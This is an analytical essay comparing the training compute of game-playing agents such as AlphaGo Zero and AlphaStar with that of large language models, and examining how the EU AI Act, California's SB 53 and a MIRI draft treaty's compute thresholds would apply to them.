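AlphaGo Zero's rank depends more than any other agent's on what is counted as training compute. With self-play included, it was the largest training run of any kind in 2017, and it held or shared the lead for between two and a half and four years, depending on which estimate is right. At 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, it was level with GPT-3 in May 2020, and the first entry in Epoch AI's table to exceed it by more than a rounding error is Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model that AI21 Labs released in August 2021. At OpenAI's lower estimate of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-3 used twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

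On learner compute alone, it would have ranked only fifth when it came out, behind GNMT, two Google image-recognition projects and an earlier version of AlphaGo. By that measure, AlphaStar would have held the record, with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's chatbot Meena equalled that figure in January 2020, and GPT-3 was the first entry in the table to exceed it.

DeepMind also put far more compute into AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master than the growth of the field would have predicted, even for leading projects. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to record-setting models, the line fitted much better without these two. The training compute of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five was not modest for its time, while that of Sophy and Swift was very modest. MuZero falls between these groups, since it used a hundredth as much compute for a single Atari game as for Go.

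The training compute of game-playing agents then stopped growing. The largest later agent in Epoch AI's table is Student of Games, a 2021 DeepMind program that plays both chess and poker and was trained with 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepNash has no figure in the table but probably used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The training compute of language models kept growing, and has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

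That growth accounts for the whole gap between AlphaStar and the newest models. Language models were at AlphaStar's level in early 2020, and GPT-6 Astra's total training compute is about 9,000 times AlphaStar's learner compute. This ratio doesn't directly measure the extra compute that a general system needs, because much of it reflects six years in which companies increased their spending on language models but not on games.

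### Reinforcement learning's share of language-model compute

A training compute total like Grok 4's covers both pretraining on text and the later training, much of it reinforcement learning, that teaches the model to solve problems, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The later stage resembles how the game-playing and robot control agents learned, but its compute isn't necessarily the amount needed to make a language model act as an agent.

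Training after pretraining used very little compute for early chatbots. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference is about 3% of InstructGPT's total, or at most a few percent given the rounding.

The share was larger for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. The difference of 6 × 10^23 is 15% of the total. DeepSeek's own figures imply a share of only 5%, with about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 on top of 2.8 million for V3. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said that post-training took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

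Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may be far higher for Grok 4. Its developer, xAI, said the reinforcement learning was at the scale of pretraining, which taken literally means about half of the total. The estimate is lower if Grok 4 started from a pretrained model that took as much compute as Grok 3. Subtracting that compute leaves 30% of the total with one of Epoch AI's figures for Grok 3 and 8% with the other. The range from 8% to 50% is so wide that it shows little more than that the share was no longer negligible in 2025. Bhatia gives only a total for GPT-6 Astra's compute, so that figure doesn't extend the series to 2026.

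Even when the later training is a small share of a language model's compute, it takes at least as much compute to instill goal pursuit as DeepMind and OpenAI used for their game agents in 2017 to 2019. At 5% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, the later training would have taken about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as AlphaStar's whole league. Epoch AI's figures put that training at about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero's entire run. If half of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, that half was about 800 times AlphaGo Zero's total.

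Total compute is also a poor guide to how well language models act. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the common name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about an eighth of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, also used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training productively, and GPT-6 Astra's total fits that forecast.

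### Why that share is not the price of agency

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces sometimes. A network with random parameters that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens has one chance in 10^50 of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would never receive a reward or learn anything. A pretrained model may solve the same problem once in twenty attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

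Pretraining also supplies most of what an agent needs to act. Booking a flight or repairing a program requires understanding the request, knowing roughly how websites or code work, and recognising when something has gone wrong. A model learns all of this by predicting text. Later training teaches it to apply that knowledge over many steps and to keep going after a failure.

Of the six agents, AlphaStar is the closest parallel to language models because it learned from human games before it began reinforcement learning. An estimate of the compute needed to train an agent to play StarCraft II would omit that first stage if it counted only AlphaStar's reinforcement learning.

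OpenVLA, a robot-control model from 2024, combines Meta's Llama 2-7B language model with two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. According to Epoch AI's table, training these three parts took about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, out of a total of 1.1 × 10^23 for the finished model. Only about a tenth of the total was specific to controlling robots. That tenth, about 10^22 FLOP, was still around 200,000 times the upper limit for the training compute of Swift, which did not have to follow written instructions or recognise unfamiliar objects.

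The agent's training compute can reasonably be counted in two ways. On Epoch AI's figures, a developer who already has DeepSeek-V3 needs about 18% more compute to turn it into R1, while a developer starting from nothing needs the compute for both stages. Neither amount can be attributed to agency alone, because pretraining also made V3 useful for tasks such as answering questions and translating text. Any rule for dividing the compute between agency and these other uses is a convention.

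The cost of further training a pretrained model may matter more for policy than the larger cost of pretraining it. Once a company publishes the model's parameters, as DeepSeek and Meta do, anyone can start from them without paying for pretraining.

### General models and the same games

A language model could be compared with one of the agents by their results if both played the same game. There is little evidence of this kind, because few of these games are well suited to testing a system that works in text.

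In 2025, general models were far worse at chess than specialists such as MuZero, which had matched AlphaZero at the game with a compute budget thousands of times smaller than a leading language model's. That August, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models, organised by Google's Kaggle platform, in which entrants could not use chess programs. It played like an amateur, and one entrant lost its match because it kept choosing illegal moves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is little evidence about GPT-6 or its rivals. It does show that a broad model at the scale of 2025 had not picked up expert chess as a by-product of its training, even though its training text must have included huge numbers of recorded games.

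General models have had more success with video games. 3DM reports that GPT-6 can finish *Portal*, a first-person puzzle game, and *RimWorld*, a colony management game, without help. This is evidence of GPT-6's breadth, but not of whether it would beat AlphaStar at StarCraft II, because none of the six agents plays either game and neither game has an expert opponent who adapts to the player. AlphaStar would need a new interface, a new reward and a new training run to play *Portal*. A single trained copy of Sophy could not even switch to another track.

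Some of these tasks require faster responses than a large language model can give if it reasons in text before it acts. Swift and OpenAI Five act within a fraction of a second. Such a language model takes seconds or minutes, so it could not fly Swift's course directly, however well it understood drone racing.

In a turn-based game, a language model could reason at length before each move, but its run-time compute would be high. AlphaGo Zero's five-second search takes about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A language model of GPT-3's size performs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so with the same compute it could generate roughly 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of reasoning per move. Today's reasoning models often write many times that for a hard problem. A general model that matched AlphaGo Zero by reasoning in text would probably use much more compute on every move, in addition to its far larger training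 run.

The comparison changes again if the general model has a computer. KataGo is free to download, and a model that can install and run it will play Go as well as KataGo does, with the same ring flaw. A capable coding agent could also train a specialist, since Jones's fastest Hex agent and Swift's control policy each needed less than three hours on one gaming graphics card. Because the specialists are small, a general model can extend its abilities by obtaining one whenever a task calls for it. The training compute behind the resulting play then comes partly from each system, which a table with a separate row for every model can't show.

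### Is agency cheap and breadth expensive?

One argument drawn from the compute gap is, roughly, that agency takes little compute and that the additional compute used to train language models goes toward breadth. According to this argument, the six agents pursued goals effectively, against resistance, after training runs of between 10^16 and a few times 10^23 FLOP. Leading language models take 10^26 or more, and they have the breadth that the agents lack.

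AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are the best evidence to test this with, because both took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP on the estimates used here. AlphaGo Zero played Go far above human level but could do nothing else, while GPT-3 could write passable text on almost any subject but was unreliable at any task that took many steps. GPT-3's breadth therefore took no more compute than mastery of Go by DeepMind's 2017 method, which contradicts the slogan as it stands. A more accurate version is that competence and breadth can each be reached with about that much compute, but having both in one system has taken 10^26 FLOP.

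KataGo, a later Go agent, took about 150 times less compute in its original training run than AlphaGo Zero did. If the comparison uses the most efficient known method for Go, which is fair, it should also replace GPT-3 with an equally efficient successor, because methods for training language models have improved too.

#### The tasks differ

The six agents' figures weaken the idea that agency requires a typical amount of training compute. All six have the same autonomy on the grades given earlier, and all performed at about champion or professional level or above. Yet their compute varies by a factor of six million, from Swift to AlphaGo Zero. The variation follows the task and the method: how much the policy has to perceive, how delayed its rewards are, and whether it searches. Swift's figure is therefore neither a lower bound on the compute that agency in general requires nor an estimate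 of it.

Training Grok 4 took about as much compute as 1,600 runs like AlphaGo Zero's, or between 2,300 and 3,600 leagues like AlphaStar's. If such a model can do more than a few thousand distinct tasks to a useful standard, it needed less compute per task than AlphaStar did for one game, though it won't be a champion at most of them. Each additional task can take little compute even when the total is enormous, because the tasks share what the model learned in pretraining.

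DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP, a small fraction of AlphaStar's. Gato learned its games by imitating specialised agents that had already mastered them, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train those agents, so the total compute behind Gato's abilities was higher.

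#### Free simulators

Every agent had a simulator that supplied unlimited practice and a clear score. The training compute totals leave out the computation used to run the simulator, but this is not their main omission. Even at a generous 10^11 operations per second each, the roughly 50,000 processor cores that ran StarCraft II for AlphaStar's league could have performed only about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP in 44 days, adding about a tenth to the league's total.

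The agents' larger advantage was that a simulator existed at all. Nobody has software that can simulate running a company or negotiating a contract thousands of times faster than real time and then determine who won, and more compute would not provide it. The agents' figures therefore measure the compute needed to learn when practice is plentiful and the result is indisputable, and they can't be applied to tasks without those conditions.

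A computer can check the results of some important tasks, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. Developers of language models already use reinforcement learning heavily in these areas, and the agents' record is a better guide there than it is for business or diplomacy.

#### Uncounted research runs

All these figures leave out the compute used for research before the final run, which at language-model companies includes generating synthetic data and training models that they never release. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for much less than the original cost.

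The omission matters most for the smallest agents. If Sony AI completed a thousand runs like Sophy's during development, which the number of its consoles would have allowed, the project used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Grok 4's final run used about 10^8 times as much compute as one Sophy run, but only about 10^5 times as much as a thousand of them. A full comparison would also have to count xAI's experiments, and language-model developers use very large amounts of compute on experiments too. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

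Counting research compute would therefore change the ratios, perhaps by a factor of a thousand for Sophy, but would not reverse any of them. It is a stronger objection to the claim that such agents take little compute to develop, because the developers of a new kind of agent would have no known method to copy and would have to do the research themselves.

#### No common scale

The argument also requires a way to show that the agents and the language models have comparable agency, so that the difference in compute can be attributed to something else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade both kinds of system, and give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade for autonomy. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much.

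Claude and AlphaGo score the same on autonomy, although Claude was trained with 14,000 times as much compute. This doesn't establish that agency takes little compute, because the additional compute may have increased agency as well as generality. Claude scores 3 on generality and AlphaGo 1, but Claude also scores two grades higher on both efficacy and goal complexity, which the scheme treats as parts of agency. The grades only rank systems, so they don't show whether the step from 2 to 4 in goal complexity is larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 3 in generality, or how much compute a given increase in agency requires.

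Counting steps isn't enough to compare the agents' tasks with those of language models. A game of Dota 2 takes more decisions than most tasks people give to a language model, but many of those decisions are small adjustments to a hero's movement. Win rates against experts aren't enough either, because they exist for games but not for most office work.

A direct test would give both kinds of system a game that neither has seen and the same compute for practice. AlphaGo Zero could not make a first move, because its network accepts only a Go board and can output only Go moves. Its developers could train the same method on the new game, but that would test the method rather than the trained agent, and people would be choosing the inputs and the reward. GPT-6 could read the rules and start playing. The argument from the compute gap depends on being able to settle in advance whether this advantage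 should count as greater breadth or greater agency.

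## Which of these agents legal compute thresholds would cover

No current legal compute threshold would cover any of the six agents. AlphaGo Zero, which used the most compute, used about a thirtieth of the threshold for the European Union's extra rules on powerful models and about a three-hundredth of California's threshold. Both laws also apply only to general-purpose models, so a Go program would be exempt however much compute it used. A draft treaty with much lower thresholds is not restricted to general-purpose models and would put between two and four of the agents under supervision.

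### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 27, 2026. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Both rules apply only to general-purpose models, so neither covers AlphaGo Zero.

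A second, lower threshold helps to decide which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP and also require that the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. One of its examples, a language model with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the figure for AlphaStar's league.

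The test is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Another of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games, matches the agents almost exactly. It has three times AlphaGo Zero's training compute but is out of scope because it can't generate language, images or video. Its narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion.

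An earlier draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after concluding that the models below 10^23 in its list of examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not mean to cover. OpenAI Five would have exceeded the draft's threshold, but the draft's criteria also included the ability to generate text or images.

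OpenVLA, the robot-control model built on Llama 2, is just over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the training of its language and image components counts. It is debatable whether OpenVLA "can generate language", because it contains a language model but its developers trained it to output robot commands.

The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it enforces the rules for general-purpose models with fines from August 2, 2026. The Act's definition also excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, which would probably exempt most of the six agents.

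### What counts as training compute in the EU

An annex to the guidelines gives developers two rules for calculating training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative compute, which includes the forward passes that generated any training data not available to the public. This includes data they discarded, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total.

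The annex does not mention self-play. But self-play games are training data that a model generates, so the cumulative rule should include them, along with the 1,600 network evaluations behind each of AlphaGo Zero's moves. AlphaGo Zero then has two totals under one set of guidelines:

| Threshold | What developers count | AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | parameter updates | 6.5 × 10^20 | 0.7% |
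| 10^25 | parameter updates and generated data | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |

AlphaGo Zero's training compute would be three times the lower threshold if self-play counted, but the rule that sets that threshold excludes self-play. The rules that include self-play set a threshold so high that counting it doesn't change which agents are covered.

The cumulative rule has an exception for synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The exception is sensible for text collected from the web, but it would have let DeepMind cut AlphaGo Zero's total nearly 500-fold by publishing all 29 million self-play games, without changing the training.

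AlphaStar reaches the 10^23 FLOP threshold only if its league counts as one model. The 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP of learner compute was split among twelve agents with separate parameters, so each agent's own updates took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. There is a good argument for counting the whole league, since the main agents owed much of their skill to the exploiters that trained against them, and the annex generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. However, the annex excludes "auxiliary" models, such as value functions and reward models, and it is unclear whether an exploiter is one. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30% of the true value, so a developer could honestly report the league's total as above or below the threshold.

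Some of the annex's other rules affect how much of an agent's training compute counts, but none of them moves an agent across a threshold. A developer who starts from existing parameters has to include the compute that trained them, so all ten months of OpenAI Five's training would count, including the surgery. The annex leaves out the training of value functions, such as Sophy's two critics, which removes 9 of the 16 forward-pass equivalents in each update. It also excludes experiments that only taught the developers something, which covers most of Sony AI's other Sophy runs.

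### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists three conditions a model must meet for the law to cover it. Its developer must have designed it for generality of output, it must be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, and its training must have used a broad dataset and more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total. None of the six agents meets any of the three conditions.

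Whether a law counts integer operations could matter for AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind probably ran its self-play on Google's first TPUs, which did integer arithmetic. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a very literal reading would exclude the self-play computation, while California's wording includes it.

Counting simulator compute would not bring any of the agents near the limit either. If the processors that ran Dota 2 for OpenAI Five had stayed at their maximum number of 172,800 for all 180 days, at a generous 10^11 operations per second each, they would add 2.7 × 10^23 operations. The limit would still be about 280 times the total.

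SB 53 addresses autonomous behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention or evading the control of its developer or user. But these risks matter under the law only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a smaller model that could do the same things would create no duties.

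### A draft treaty with lower limits

Proposals for an international cap on training compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. It would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP.

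The draft's definition of AI covers systems that plan, learn or act, whether or not they are general. Its definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". Scher and colleagues don't specify whether the operations that generate the games count towards the limits, but the more natural reading is that they do, since self-play is part of the run. The table compares the agents' compute totals, including experience compute, with the thresholds in all three sets of rules.

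| Agent | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger the EU's 10^25 is | How many times larger California's 10^26 is | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.2 × 10^23 | 31 | 310 | monitored if self-play counts |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 1.4–2.2 × 10^23 | 45–70 | 450–700 | monitored |
| OpenAI Five | 8.9 × 10^22 | 110 | 1,100 | monitored |
| MuZero, Go | 2–3 × 10^22 | 330–500 | 3,300–5,000 | monitored if self-play counts |
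| Sophy, one policy | 3–5 × 10^18 | 2–3 million | 20–30 million | unrestricted |
| Swift | at most 5.3 × 10^16 | at least 190 million | at least 1.9 billion | unrestricted |

Monitoring would be a heavy burden for a game project. The developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site. It could use only methods on an approved list, so DeepMind could not have used league training for AlphaStar until an international body had added that method to the list.

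The draft does allow exemptions for narrow systems. The same body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as training self-driving cars or medical systems, and could let them exceed 10^24 FLOP. The draft's examples don't include games, but a Go program would be an easy candidate for exemption.

The treaty remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds and describes a series of smaller steps by which the United States and China might reach an agreement.

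Replications show how quickly more efficient training could weaken even these limits. AlphaGo Zero's run in 2017 was 32 times over the monitoring threshold, while KataGo's original run in 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, was five times under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or ninefold in two years, but for Go it fell about 150-fold in that time. To address this problem, the draft restricts research into more efficient training and lets officials lower the thresholds. But MIRI says the research restrictions are aimed at general-purpose AI and that narrow applications are permitted, so work like KataGo's might well continue.

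The draft treaty also requires owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sokota and colleagues used exactly 16 H100s for the main training run of Ataraxos, their Stratego champion. They could have trained it under the treaty without telling anyone, provided they kept the four other chips they used in a separate system.

### Further training of an existing model

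The rules differ most over training after pretraining. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1, for example, took between 5% and 18% of V3's compute. R1's total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP makes it a general-purpose model in the EU, but is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so another company could have done this further training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Repeating what DeepSeek did would take well under a third. The draft treaty would make the same training illegal, because it took at least 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the limit for further training is 10^23 FLOP. California counts further training towards a model's total compute but sets no separate limit for it.

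Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew. They name Swift as an exception, with fine-tuning that took about 200% as much compute as its earlier training. Kaufmann and colleagues' step counts give only 20%, so the 200% figure may be ten times too high.

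The recommendation to count only pretraining compute suits the language models of 2024 better than it suits these agents or newer models. Such a count would include AlphaStar's imitation of human games but omit all of its league training, and it could leave out as much as half of Grok 4's training compute. The EU's cumulative count and California's law both include later training, and the way these agents were trained supports that choice.

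### What the agents' figures add to the dispute

In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds*, Sara Hooker criticised fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Critics also point out that a developer can copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or use more compute when the model runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a threshold that accounted for run-time compute would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

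The agents support part of this criticism. A system can reach champion level after a training run far below any legal threshold, and the compute needed for a fixed skill can fall much faster than a legislature could revise the threshold. But the agents are weak evidence about risk, because beating people at Go or Gran Turismo harms nobody. Swift, which flies a real drone, comes closest to a dangerous ability, but it works only on a mapped course. DeepSeek-R1 is a better example for the critics, because it is a general system that can write code, and its training compute is still below 10^25 FLOP.

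Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that training compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, they would use a threshold only to pick out general-purpose models for closer examination, and would base most safety requirements on the results. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and would leave those partly to other laws, such as rules for particular uses of AI.

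The agents' figures don't undermine that position, because a filter for general models doesn't need to cover a Go program. But they do show why such a filter could not be extended to agents in general. Compute tracks skill within one game but not across tasks, and a single threshold low enough to include Swift would include almost every neural network that anyone trains.

Regulators could in principle set a separate threshold for each kind of narrow system. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data and 10^26 for other models. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar would have exceeded a threshold for games similar to the biological one. Heim and Koessler suggest two conditions for such a threshold: compute must track risk within the domain, and only a manageable number of developers should be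 able to reach it.

Games would fail the second condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's run would cost about $220,000 and KataGo's original run about $1,400. Regulators may struggle even with the present thresholds, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. If regulators raised the thresholds to keep those numbers manageable, the agents would be even further below the thresholds.

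Proposals to restrict AI to tools, such as Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, would limit autonomy or generality directly, as well as compute. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a rule covering every system with an autonomy grade of 3 would include all six agents, even a harmless Go program. If the rule applied only to systems that also had a generality grade of 3, it would exclude all six but include Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

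The six agents have the same autonomy grade but used very different amounts of training compute, so a regulator can't rely on compute instead of measuring autonomy. The agents' figures don't show whether a regulator could measure autonomy reliably enough to enforce a limit. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but a model's autonomy also depends on the tools and permissions people give it after training.
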